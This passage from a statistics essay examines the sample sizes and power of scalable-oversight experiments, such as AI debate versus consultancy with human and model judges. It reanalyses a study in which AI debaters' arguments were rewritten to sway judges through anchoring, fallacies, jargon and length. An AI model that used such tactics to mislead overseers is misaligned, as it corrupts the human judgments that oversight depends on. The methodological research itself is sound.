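An experiment with model judges suggests that this may be what happened. Khan and colleagues ran debates with quotations alone, with arguments alone and with both. Judges were more accurate with quotations alone than with both, because free text gave the debater with the wrong answer more room to mislead. Human judges might respond differently, but the result matches the small drop in the single-turn experiment. The 2022 null results and the later successes may therefore both be correct. Arguments seem to add little when the judge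 already has good evidence, while opposing experts help by bringing out evidence that a single dishonest expert would hide.

### Significant results from small studies

Small studies distort positive results as well. A result is significant only if the estimate is about two standard errors from zero, so when the true effect is smaller than that, every significant estimate is an overestimate. Gelman and Carlin call this a *Type M* (magnitude) error, and call the average factor of overestimation the *exaggeration ratio*. A significant estimate can also point in the wrong direction, which they call a *Type S* (sign) error. Let $D$ be the true effect, assumed positive, and $s$ the standard error. The probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign is

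$$\frac{\Phi(-1.96-D/s)}{\Phi(D/s-1.96)+\Phi(-1.96-D/s)},$$

where the denominator is the study's power.

Gelman and Carlin give the example of a study that reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of about 8 points. Voters rarely change their minds that much during a campaign, and Gelman and Carlin considered 2 points a generous guess for the true difference. If the true difference were 2 points, a study of that size would have 6% power. Significant estimates from such studies would be almost ten times too large on average, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign.

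Oversight studies have standard errors of a similar size. The standard error was about 5.4 points in Michael and colleagues' comparison of human debate with human consultancy. The next table shows what would happen if researchers repeated that comparison many times, with consultancy at 74%, and looked only at the significant results.

| True benefit of debate | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Share with the wrong sign |
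|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6% | 13 points | 16% |
| 5 points | 15% | 14 points | 1% |
| 10 points | 46% | 15 points | Under 0.1% |
| 15 points | 83% | 17 points | Under 0.1% |

The significant estimates are about the same size whatever the true benefit. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* reports a similar pattern in simulations, where significant estimates were about 1.4 times too large at 46% power and 1.8 times at 22%.

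The debate result is therefore a fairly reliable guide to the direction of the effect, unless the true benefit is tiny, but not to its size. The observed 10 points is about the smallest difference that could have been significant in a study of this size. If the true benefit were 5 points, the study could only have produced a null result or an estimate at least twice the true benefit.

Gelman and Carlin insist that the assumed true effect come from outside the study. For debate, the best outside evidence is the 10-point advantage that Khan and colleagues found with a larger sample. That result makes a true benefit of only 2 points less plausible, but it is not a direct replication because their debaters were AI systems and their judges had much more practice.

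Some statisticians doubt that these error rates are useful. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they help neither to design a study nor to interpret one, and that researchers should test against the smallest effect worth caring about. To warn readers of exaggeration, it recommends the *critical effect size*, the smallest estimate that would have been significant. This is simpler because it requires no guess about the true effect. For the human debates, it is about 10 points. The table also shows how large the exaggeration could be, but the two approaches lead to similar conclusions about the debate study.

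Low power also makes it less likely that a significant result reflects a real effect. Suppose researchers test 100 oversight methods, of which 20 work. With 80% power, they will detect 16 of the 20. About 4 of the 80 useless methods will also reach significance by chance, so four in five significant results are real. With 20% power, they will detect only 4 of the methods that work and still get about 4 false positives, so half of the significant results are false.

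A small sample can also inflate a before-and-after comparison. In Carro and colleagues' main result, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, a gain of 16 points (p = 0.028). These judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, while the consultancy group started at 51.3%. If the low start was partly bad luck, some of the gain is a return to the judges' usual accuracy. After the sessions, debate judges were about 9 points ahead of consultancy judges. The published percentages fit 92 debate judges and 80 consultancy judges, which would give a 95% interval for that difference of about −6 to +24 points. Debate may well have helped these judges, but the 16-point gain probably overestimates its effect.

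## What happens when one study tests many protocols and subgroups

A sample large enough to test one protocol is usually too small to test several and also determine which kinds of judge benefit most. Dividing the sample leaves fewer judges in each group. Running more tests also produces more false positives, so researchers have to require stronger evidence from each test.

### Smaller groups and stricter thresholds

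With 514 independent judgments, a study of two protocols has 80% power to detect a difference between 74% and 84%. If the researchers spread the same judgments over five protocols, each protocol gets about 103, and the power of any one comparison falls to 43%. If they then look at only half of the judges, such as those with a scientific background, the power falls to 24%.

If no protocol differs from any other, four independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result, and 20 tests have a 64% chance. The *Bonferroni correction* keeps this chance at or below 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so each of four tests is held to a level of 0.0125. The table gives the power to detect the same 10-point difference with and without this correction.

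| Comparison | Judgments per group | Power of a single test | Power with a correction for four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two protocols, all judges | 257 | 80% | 62% |
| Two of five protocols, all judges | 103 | 43% | 23% |
| Two of five protocols, half of the judges | 51 | 24% | 11% |

Dividing a study's judgments among five protocols reduces power much more than correcting for the extra tests does. With that correction, a study that makes four tests needs 365 judgments per group instead of 257 to restore 80% power, and one that makes ten tests needs 436.

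The *Holm–Bonferroni method* gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and loses less power. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiply the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted p-value is lower than the one before it, they raise it to match. For example, if four tests give p-values of 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.200, the adjusted values are 0.040, 0.045, 0.045 and 0.200, so three results are significant at the 0.05 level. Bonferroni would multiply every p-value by four, and only the first result would remain significant.

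### Four rhetorical tactics in detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports a pre-registered experiment on whether the style of an argument can sway judges. Two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story, one of whom was the real culprit, and 369 people each judged one debate. For 297 of them, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgment. The rewritten side kept returning to its opening facts (anchoring), used logical fallacies, adopted professional-sounding jargon, or argued at greater length. It accused the real culprit in half of these debates and an innocent suspect in the other half. The remaining 72 people judged an unaltered debate.

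Across all four tactics, the rewriting shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). No single tactic had a significant effect on its own.

| Tactic | Judges | Shift | p-value | Multiplied by | Holm-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 72 | 11.1 points | 0.052 | 4 | 0.209 |
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 points | 0.105 | 3 | 0.315 |
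| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 points | 0.201 | 2 | 0.401 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 points | 0.201 | 1 | 0.401 |

(The researchers multiplied unrounded p-values, so the last digit can differ slightly. The value for jargon would be 0.201, but Holm's rule raises it to match the one above.)

The four separate results are consistent with the pooled one. Each estimate comes from about a quarter of the rewritten debates, so its standard error is about 5.5 to 5.8 points, twice that of the pooled estimate. If every tactic shifted verdicts by 8.6 points, each test would have had only about 33% power before correction. All four tests would have missed the effect about one time in five, or about half the time at the corrected threshold. The study also could not show which tactic is the most dangerous. Differences between the tactics were not significant (p = 0.956), but the study had a good chance of detecting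 a difference between two tactics only if it was roughly 20 points or more.

The pooled estimate of 8.6 points assumes that rewriting shifts judges equally in both directions, which may not hold. The estimate is half the difference between two groups. When the rewriting favoured the first speaker, 66.9% of judges sided with that speaker, compared with 49.7% when it favoured the second. In the unaltered debates, 70.8% sided with the first speaker. Compared with those debates, rewriting the first speaker's arguments gained nothing, and the whole effect came from rewriting the second speaker's. The statistical model predicts 61.0% for the unaltered debates, but with only 72 judges in that group, the gap between 61.0% and 70.8% could be chance (p is about 0.05). The estimate also applies only to tactics that had already shown some promise, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only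 if it moved at least one of six language models towards the rewritten side and none away from it.

### Only four stories

All the debates came from four stories, which differed greatly in difficulty. Among the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy by story was 72%, 66%, 51% and 29%. The researchers rewrote both sides' arguments in every story, so these differences do not distort the pooled effect of 8.6 points, but they make it harder to say what would happen with other stories. If the effect varied between stories with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error for stories in general would be about 5.8 points instead of 2.9, and the pooled effect would no longer be significant.

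Having only four stories is an even bigger problem for a secondary result. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second (p < 0.001). *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* attributes this difference to speaking order. But each story used only one order, and the real culprit's accuser spoke first in the two easiest stories. The p-value is based on 369 judges, although the comparison is between two stories and two others. Even if order had no effect, the two easiest stories would have the same order by chance one time in three.

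The judges' explanations raise a similar problem. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Nearly all the judges in the first group had read one of the two easier stories. In one of those stories, they were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for other judges. In the other, they did slightly worse than other judges (63% versus 76%). The researchers acknowledge that story difficulty limits the conclusions they can draw from this pattern.

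### Why interactions need so many judges

Researchers often want to know whether a method helps some judges more than others, or works better under some conditions. A difference like this in a method's effect is called an *interaction*. The method's average effect across everyone is its *main effect*.

Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why interactions are so hard to detect. Suppose $N$ judgments divide equally between two protocols, and half of the judges in each belong to group A and half to group B. If a single judgment has standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the main effect is

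$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N}.$$

The interaction is the benefit in group A minus the benefit in group B, so it combines the noise of four groups of $N/4$:

$$\sqrt{4\times\frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}}=\frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt N}.$$

When a study compares a protocol's benefit between two equally sized subgroups, the standard error of the difference (the interaction) is twice that of the average benefit (the main effect). Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore takes four times the sample needed to detect the main effect, and detecting one half as large takes 16 times. For a debate protocol with an average benefit of 10 points, these interactions would mean that the benefit differs between the subgroups by 10 points and 5 points, respectively.

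| Benefit in group A | Benefit in group B | Interaction | Judgments needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 points | 7.5 points | 5 points | 8,224 |
| 15 points | 5 points | 10 points | 2,056 |
| 20 points | 0 points | 20 points | 514 |

A study with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half that size. When such an interaction reaches significance, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size.

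The study of debates about COVID-19 claims is close to the middle row, because the difference in debate's advantage between mainstream and sceptical judges (the interaction) was about as large as the average advantage (the main effect). If the sessions were independent, the main effect would be about three standard errors from zero and the interaction only 1.6.

The figure of 16 holds only if the interaction is half as large as the main effect, an assumption that several readers of Gelman's post disputed. Gelman calls it a default for cases where an effect varies somewhat but is fairly stable. Oversight researchers sometimes have reason to expect a larger interaction. For example, they may expect debate to help judges who cannot read the source text but not those who can. Even then, the follow-up study has to be large. Data Colada gives the example of a study that finds an effect with 100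 people, followed by a second study that tests whether some change weakens the effect. If the change reduces the effect by 70%, the second study needs 800 people. By the same arithmetic, it needs 400 if the change removes the effect completely.

### When only one of two results is significant

Researchers can avoid the large sample needed to test an interaction by testing each group separately and noting that only one result is significant. This is a mistake because, as Gelman and Stern (2006) wrote in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*, "changes in statistical significance are often not themselves statistically significant". The problem also arises when the p-values are far apart. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, which most researchers would call strong evidence and no evidence.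 If they came from two identical experiments, their estimates would be only about 1.1 standard errors apart, a difference that chance could easily produce.

In the detective-story experiment, judges who correctly identified which side was biased chose that side 15.4 points less often than other judges (p = 0.014). Judges who identified the specific tactic chose the biased side 14.8 points less often (p = 0.108). The two differences are almost equal, but 88 judges had identified the side and only 33 had identified the tactic.

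Carro and colleagues' main conclusion is that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. This also contrasts a significant result with a non-significant one. Their study had five conditions, listed here with judges' accuracy before and after they read a debate or questioned a consultant.

| Condition | Judges | Before | After | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
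| Debate, same question afterwards | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

(The group sizes, partly worked out from the published percentages, add up to 493 instead of the reported 507.)

In the last two conditions, judges gave the "after" answers in the table before any discussion began. The 11-point gain in the fourth row therefore came from reading a debate. The discussion that followed left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.2%.

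Final accuracy in the second and third rows was within a percentage point, yet one result is significant and the other has a p-value of 1.0, partly because the researchers used different tests. When judges answered the same question twice, the researchers used McNemar's test, which looks only at people who changed their answer. After the debate, 19 judges switched from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong, which gives a p-value of about 0.003 before correction for multiple tests. When the second question was different, the researchers tested whether final accuracy was above the 50% expected from guessing, which gives about 0.14 before correction. The same test would have given a p-value of about 0.18 for the same-question condition, whose result was significant under McNemar's test because its judges' accuracy was so low before the debate.

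Carro and colleagues compared these two debate conditions directly. Final accuracy differed by 0.8 points, with an interval from −15.0 to +13.3, so the result is also compatible with most of the benefit disappearing on related questions.

### Debate against consultancy

The paper reports no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges, but its figures are enough to run one. Fisher's exact test on the 9-point difference in final accuracy gives a p-value of about 0.29.

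Other reasonable analyses give different results. Before the sessions, the researchers asked judges about the general topic, for example whether supersonic aircraft exist. In the consultancy group, 60% had the correct general belief, compared with 51% in the debate group. Comparing only judges with the same general belief raises debate's advantage to about 11 points, with a p-value of about 0.13. Comparing the changes in accuracy gives an advantage of 19 points, with a p-value of about 0.03, but this counts all of the debate judges' unusually low starting accuracy in debate's favor. Researchers who choose among these analyses after seeing the data can get either a significant or a nonsignificant result.

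Pooling the study's three conditions in which judges read a debate gives stronger evidence that debate improves on their initial answers than the study's main p-value does. In these conditions, 324 people answered a question, read a debate and then answered the same question again. Their accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. This is a gain of about 10 points, with a 95% interval from 5 to 16 and a p-value below 0.001. The pooled analysis is itself exploratory, but it uses all the relevant judges, and its estimate is more believable than the 16 points from the condition that happened to start lowest. The 324 judges were also 10 points more accurate than the consultancy group, but that group had just 80 people, so the p-value for this comparison is about 0.11.

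The researchers also report that voting produced the largest gains. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had judged the same debate, and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 43.1% to 62.5% (p = 0.028). The votes reuse the same judgments, so they add no independent evidence that debate works. A majority vote also exaggerates any departure from 50%. If individuals are right 58.6% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority of three will be right about 63% of the time.

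### A power analysis for a different question

Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that 200 people, 20 in each of ten groups, would give about 80% power to detect an interaction effect of $f = 0.25$ between the protocol and the judge's general belief. They ended up with more than twice as many people, so the study looks well powered.

The measure $f$ is the standard deviation of the effects across groups divided by the standard deviation of individual results within a group. Psychologists conventionally call 0.25 a medium effect. When accuracy is near 50%, a single right-or-wrong answer has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so $f = 0.25$ corresponds to 12.5 points. In a study of two protocols, each would be 12.5 points from their average, so they would differ by 25 points. Michael et al. and Khan et al. found a 10-point advantage of debate over consultancy, which is an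 $f$ of only 0.10.

The planned interaction would require the gap in accuracy between judges with correct and incorrect general beliefs to vary between protocols with a standard deviation of about 25 points. The observed gap was between 23 and 29 points under all five protocols, so this interaction probably did not exist, although the study was large enough to detect it. The paper does not report a test of the interaction. With 92 debate judges and 80 consultancy judges, the minimum detectable difference between the two protocols was about 21 points, and the power to detect a difference of 10 points was about 26%.

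Some of the largest gains among human judges appeared when the researchers divided them by belief. Among the 45 judges who began with an incorrect general belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% after a debate, with 13 switching to the right answer and 2 to the wrong one. The p-value is about 0.007 before correction for multiple tests and 0.163 after. The correction is appropriate for one result picked out of a long list, but the result would have been significant if the researchers had registered it as their only hypothesis.

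### Humans and models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares human judges with model judges. The models usually knew the answers already, so the researchers instructed them to hold either a correct or an incorrect general belief, which brought most of them close to 50% accuracy at the start. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy went from 52.3% to 50.8% after debates (p = 1.0).

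A direct comparison supports the title for this model. Human judges gained 10 points across the three pooled conditions and the model lost 1.5, a difference of about 3.5 standard errors. But under the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% (p < 0.001), about as much as the pooled human judges, and GPT-4o gained 7 points (p = 0.022). Some small open models got much worse. "Weaker AI models" vary too much for a single conclusion, and Carro and colleagues themselves describe the results for models as mixed.

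Direct comparisons can also show differences that separate tests miss. With no instructed belief, GPT-5.2 improved by 5.6 points after debates (p = 0.044) and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse by 6.3 points (p = 0.068). Neither result is strong by itself, but the two are almost four standard errors apart, so debate clearly affected these two judges differently.

### One primary comparison

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by choosing one primary comparison and giving it most of the sample. If Carro and colleagues had divided their 507 participants equally between debate and consultancy, the minimum detectable difference would have been about 12 points instead of 21. They would have learned nothing about group discussion or related questions, but they could learn little about those from the actual study anyway.

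A team that has to include several protocols can still protect the main comparison. If $k$ protocols share one comparison group, the comparisons are most precise when that group is $\sqrt{k}$ times as large as each of the others, or twice as large for four protocols. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the consultancy group was the smallest of the five. Researchers can also rank their tests in advance and run each at the full 0.05 level, as long as they stop at the first null result. This keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, but an early null result ends the confirmatory tests.

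In the detective-story experiment, the researchers varied the tactics, the stories and the side they rewrote, but they tested their main registered hypothesis, about the average effect, on all 369 judges. The variety made the result more general without splitting the sample for the main test. The researchers departed from the registered plan by splitting one hypothesis into two (whether each tactic works and whether the tactics differ in strength) and by dropping a planned comparison with language models. They also excluded 29 people under a reading-speed limit that the registration had not specified.

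Everything outside the primary comparison is exploratory, and papers should label it that way and report intervals instead of calling results significant or not. The detective-story paper reports more than a dozen further tests without correction. In one of them, people familiar with detective stories were right less often than people who were not (42% versus 58%, p = 0.048). Overconfidence might explain this difference, but more than a dozen tests have about an even chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 when no real effect exists. Testing whether the effect is real would require a new sample, with this as the registered question.

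## Choosing the sample size before the study

A new sample is useful only if it is large enough to test its hypothesis. Researchers use a *power analysis* to work out that size before recruiting judges. When judgments are independent, the formula given earlier is enough. In most oversight studies, each judge answers several questions and several judges answer each question, so the judgments are not independent and the practical method is simulation. Researchers generate data for a study of a given size, analyse them as they plan to analyse the real data, and repeat this many times to see how often the result is significant.

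Researchers first have to name the primary comparison and the test they will use for it. Giner-Sorolla, Montoya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Power to Detect What?* that power is strictly a property of a test, not of a whole study.

### The smallest effect of interest

The calculation also needs an effect size. Lakens recommends using the *smallest effect of interest*, the smallest difference that would change what researchers or others do, because nobody knows the true effect beforehand. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues suggest basing it on cost. In applied work, it is the smallest effect that would justify the expense of using the method, and in basic research, it is the smallest that other researchers could afford to study.

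Suppose a debate takes three times as much of a judge's time as a consultancy. For the same money, a developer could give each question to three consultancy judges and take the majority answer. If each judge is right 74% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right

$$0.74^3 + 3\times0.74^2\times0.26 \approx 83\%$$

of the time. Debate would have to add more than 9 points to be the better purchase, or somewhat less if the three judges tend to make the same mistakes. If debates took no longer than consultancies, even 3 points might be worth having, but detecting them would take more than 3,200 independent judgments per condition.

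Researchers should state the smallest effect they want to detect in percentage points. Power software often takes a standardised effect instead, such as Cohen's $d$, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is "small" and 0.5 is "medium", but how many percentage points these values represent depends on what the researchers count as one observation.

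| Outcome | Standard deviation | Difference if $d$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, accuracy near 50% | 50 points | 10 points |
| One answer, accuracy near 90% | 30 points | 6 points |
| A participant's average over 4 questions | About 20 points | 4 points |
| A participant's average over 48 questions | About 5 points | 1 point |

(The last two rows use the spread of scores in the two experiments by Recchia and colleagues.)

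Odds ratios have the same problem. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a study of AI advice to clinicians that had over 80% power to detect an odds ratio of 1.8. If answers were scored as right or wrong, that ratio would mean a gain in accuracy of 14 percentage points from a baseline of 50%, but only 4 points from a baseline of 90%.

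### Effect sizes from pilots and conventions

Researchers who don't want to choose a smallest effect of interest often use a conventional value. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people monitoring drones with AI support, assumed a "medium" effect of $f$ = 0.25 and arrived at a sample size of 271. In a comparison of two protocols near 50% accuracy, that effect would be a gap of 25 percentage points. Conventional values don't reflect what a protocol costs or what other studies of it have found.

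Planning a study around the effect seen in a pilot tends to make the sample too small. Suppose debate truly helps by 10 points (74% versus 84%) and a team runs a pilot with 40 independent judgments per condition. The standard error is about 9 points, so the pilot could easily show a gain of 20 points or none at all. A team that sees 20 points will plan for 49 judgments per condition, which gives only 23% power to detect the true 10-point benefit. A team that sees no gain will probably drop the idea, so the pilots that lead to a full study are mostly the ones that overestimated the effect. Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, call this *follow-up bias*. They also warn against using eta squared, a common measure of effect size, to plan a study.

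Published effects are inflated for a similar reason. Simonsohn (2013), in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, argues that journals mostly publish significant results, so a replication planned around a published effect will usually be too small.

Pilots are still useful for learning how long a judgment takes, how many judges guess and whether dishonest experts mislead anyone. They also give a rough first estimate of how much judges and questions vary. With 10 judges, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, so researchers should repeat the power analysis with more pessimistic values. The sepsis researchers did this for the intraclass correlation, and their 250 participants gave enough power at any value from 0.1 to 0.4.

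*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) used simulation to choose its sample size. The researchers fitted a mixed model to pilot data from 57 people, simulated studies with 100 to 500 participants, and chose 300, which gave over 80% power. Simulating from a mixed model is a good way to account for repeated answers from the same person. But if the simulations also used the pilot's effect estimates, the 80% figure is as uncertain as those estimates. Using the pilot's variances with the smallest effect of interest would avoid this problem.

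### Simulating the study

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend simulation for research on natural language processing, where the usual formulas often don't fit. Their algorithm counts a run as a success only if the result is significant and points in the right direction. Adapted to debate and consultancy, it looks like this:

```
for each combination of J judges and Q questions:
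    successes = 0
    repeat 1,000 times:
        draw a level of skill for each judge
        draw a difficulty for each question
        draw the benefit of debate for each question
        assign half of the judges to debate, half to consultancy
        for each judge and each question:
            work out the judge's chance of being right
            draw a right or wrong answer with that chance
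        fit the planned model to all the answers
        if p < 0.05 and debate is ahead:
            successes = successes + 1
    power = successes / 1,000
```

Researchers set the average benefit in the simulation to the smallest effect of interest, then increase the number of judges or questions until power reaches the target. With 1,000 runs, a power estimate of 80% is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

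Skill, difficulty and benefit are best combined as log-odds, which keeps every chance of a correct answer between 0% and 100%. Variation between judges and questions then moves the average accuracies towards 50%, so researchers should check that the simulated averages match the ones they intended. They should also repeat the simulation with the benefit set to zero. About 5% of those runs should give a significant result, and a much higher share means the planned analysis produces too many false positives.

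*Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, a tutorial with code, covers planning from published data, planning without any data, and choosing the number of questions.

### A worked grid

The next table gives the power of a study in which judges are right 74% of the time under consultancy and 84% under debate. Half of the judges work under each protocol, and everyone answers the same questions. Accuracy varies between judges under the same protocol with a standard deviation of 10 points, and question difficulty varies with a standard deviation of 15 points. The benefit of debate also varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, so debate lowers accuracy on about a quarter of them.

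| Judges in total | 10 questions | 30 questions | 60 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| 50 | 31% | 62% | 77% |
| 100 | 37% | 77% | 92% |

(These values come from the variance formula for judges and questions given earlier, corrected for small samples. A simulation would give similar but not identical numbers.)

If 50 judges answer 10 questions each, the study collects 500 judgments. It would have 79% power if those judgments were independent, but in this example they are not, and its power is 31%. Doubling the number of judges raises power by only 6 points, while tripling the number of questions doubles it. To reach 80% power, the study needs about 56 judges with 60 questions each, or 100 judges with 34 each.

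Both options take more than 3,000 judgments, but a better design needs only 1,000. If 100 judges answer 10 questions each, spread evenly over a pool of 60 so that every question appears equally often under both protocols, the power is about 79%. If all 100 judges answer the same 10 questions instead, the power is 37%.

Power depends heavily on how much the benefit varies between questions, which is also the assumption researchers know least about. With 100 judges and 30 questions, power is 91% if the standard deviation of the benefit is 10 points and 61% if it is 20. The smallest effect of interest matters even more. If it were 5 points instead of 10, the largest study in the table would have only 39% power.

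### Human ratings in language research

Card and colleagues also used simulation to find out what typical studies in their field could detect. From 41 papers at a 2019 conference, they collected 117 comparisons in which people had rated text from a new system and from the best existing one. In 69% of the comparisons, people rated 100 texts or fewer, and the most common design had three workers rate each text.

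The simulations needed seven numbers: the baseline, the effect, the residual variance, the variation between workers, the variation between texts, and how much the difference between the two systems varied across workers and across texts. Papers rarely reported such details, and for 28% of the comparisons they did not even give the number of workers. Card and colleagues therefore estimated the variances from several large public datasets. With the values typical of most of those datasets, a design with three workers and 100 texts had adequate power only for differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale. With more favourable values, it still could not reliably detect a difference of a twentieth of the scale.

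Automatically scored tests can also be too small. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the minimum detectable improvement was about 1.6 points, but papers that claimed a new record had improved on their baselines by an average of 0.6 points.

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey in which only 23% of papers on text generation reported a statistical analysis of their results. The estimates by Card and colleagues are for ratings, so they do not apply directly to oversight studies, which usually measure whether answers are right or wrong. But few oversight studies publish variances either, so anyone planning a new one also has to guess them.

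### Recchia and colleagues' first experiment

Recchia and colleagues are among the few oversight researchers who planned their sample sizes with a power analysis, and their two experiments illustrate what it can and cannot do. The first is the chatbot experiment described earlier, in which half of the 192 participants also read an argument for each answer. The researchers' planned 85% power for $d$ = 0.2 applied only to the test of whether assisted people would beat the model's own accuracy of 75%. (The two-sided test they reported has about 79% power for an effect of that size, and a one-sided test would have 87%.)

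In that test, assisted people were right 71% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone (p = 0.007). The 95% interval for their accuracy ran from 68% to 74%, which excludes any advantage over the model.

The comparison between the two protocols matters more for oversight. Participants who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%. The 95% interval for this 4-point difference extends about 6 points either way, from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 10, or 6.5 points either way if all 768 answers are treated as independent. The same $d$ of 0.2 corresponds to 4 points here, and two groups of 96 people gave only about 28% power to detect it. The pre-registered tests, which compared the groups' improvement instead of their final accuracy, were also non-significant. They are noisier still because they include the participants' first guesses.

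The model's own answer was wrong on only one of each participant's four questions, and oversight could help most on those questions. In an exploratory analysis, participants who had read the arguments were more accurate on these questions than those who had not (p < 0.001). With only 192 such answers, 72 of them correct, a p-value that low requires a difference of roughly 23 percentage points. But a 23-point benefit on a quarter of the questions raises overall accuracy by less than 6 points, and the minimum detectable difference was about 8. A comparison of overall accuracy could therefore easily miss a large benefit on these questions.

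*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when people judged whether emails were genuine or fraudulent. Each person saw ten emails, and the AI system was wrong about two of them. Some people saw only the system's answer, while others also saw which features of the email it had detected. Overall accuracy was 81% for the first group and 83% for the second, which was not a significant difference. On the emails that the system got wrong, accuracy was 55% for the first group and 68% for the second (p = 0.047 after correction). A 13-point gain on a fifth of the emails adds only 2.6 points to overall accuracy.

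The exploratory benefit that Recchia and colleagues found needs to be tested in a new study. Reading both arguments made participants less inclined to adopt the model's answer, which helps when the model is wrong but could hurt when it is right. In 20 of the 72 correct cases, the chatbot supported the right answer during the conversation after giving the wrong one beforehand. If each participant again got one question of this kind, the new study would need about 730 people to detect a 10-point benefit.

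Including more questions that the model gets wrong would make a study cheaper. In consultancy, the expert is wrong half the time, so a study has equal power for questions where the expert is right and questions where the expert is wrong. But people who know that an adviser is often wrong will be more suspicious, and Recchia and colleagues wanted to study people who had good reason to trust the model.

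Their planned analysis also had problems. The mixed models had terms for participants, questions and several other characteristics. Some models failed to converge, and others gave a *singular fit*, which usually means the software estimated one of the variances as zero. The experiment drew on a pool of 192 questions and averaged four answers per question and four per participant, which is little data for estimating either kind of variation. The researchers reported simpler models alongside the planned ones. Fitting the planned models to simulated data would probably have exposed the problem before the study began.

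### Recchia and colleagues' second experiment

For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers who had already completed a short version of the task. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, again on law, medicine and Lojban. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. Every participant earned $17.50 per question, or at least $89,000 in total across the group.

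This time the sample size came from a simulation of the comparison between the two groups. It gave 90% power to detect an improvement of about 8 percentage points, or four more correct answers out of 48. GPT-4 was wrong on 12 of the questions, so the guidance would have had to help participants catch a third of GPT-4's errors without causing new mistakes.

Participants with the guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74% (p = 0.19). The standard deviations were 6 and 4 points, which puts the 95% interval for the effect of the guidance at about −3 to +1 points. This null result is much more informative than the one from the first experiment, because it rules out improvements of more than about 1 point, including the 8-point improvement.

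The study was far more precise than planned. With 53 people per group, 90% power to detect an 8-point difference implies that the researchers expected a standard deviation of about 13 points between participants. The actual standard deviation was about 5 points, which reduced the minimum detectable difference to about 3 points. Participants' scores were probably so similar because most people accepted GPT-4's answers. Anyone who accepted all of them would have scored exactly 75%.

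The interval applies only to these 48 questions. If the effect of the guidance varied between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval for other questions of the same kind would extend almost 5 points either way instead of 2. An improvement of 8 points would still be very unlikely.

Poor guidance explains the null result better than low power does. Experts looked at the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong and judged that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A study with better guidance could have a different result.

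The researchers also compared the participants with 10 people who did the research without AI help and were right 73% of the time. With so few people and a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 82%, so it would be premature to conclude that GPT-4's answers made no difference.

The researchers recruited participants in two waves, and between the waves they changed the instructions and added a bonus for correct answers. The guidance significantly lowered accuracy in the first wave (p = 0.027) but made no clear difference in the second (p = 0.54). Chance could explain the difference between the two effects, so this is weak evidence that the new incentives mattered.

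In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues call the first experiment preliminary and the second their main one. They say their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". This is fair, since neither experiment tested debate over several rounds.

### Stopping early

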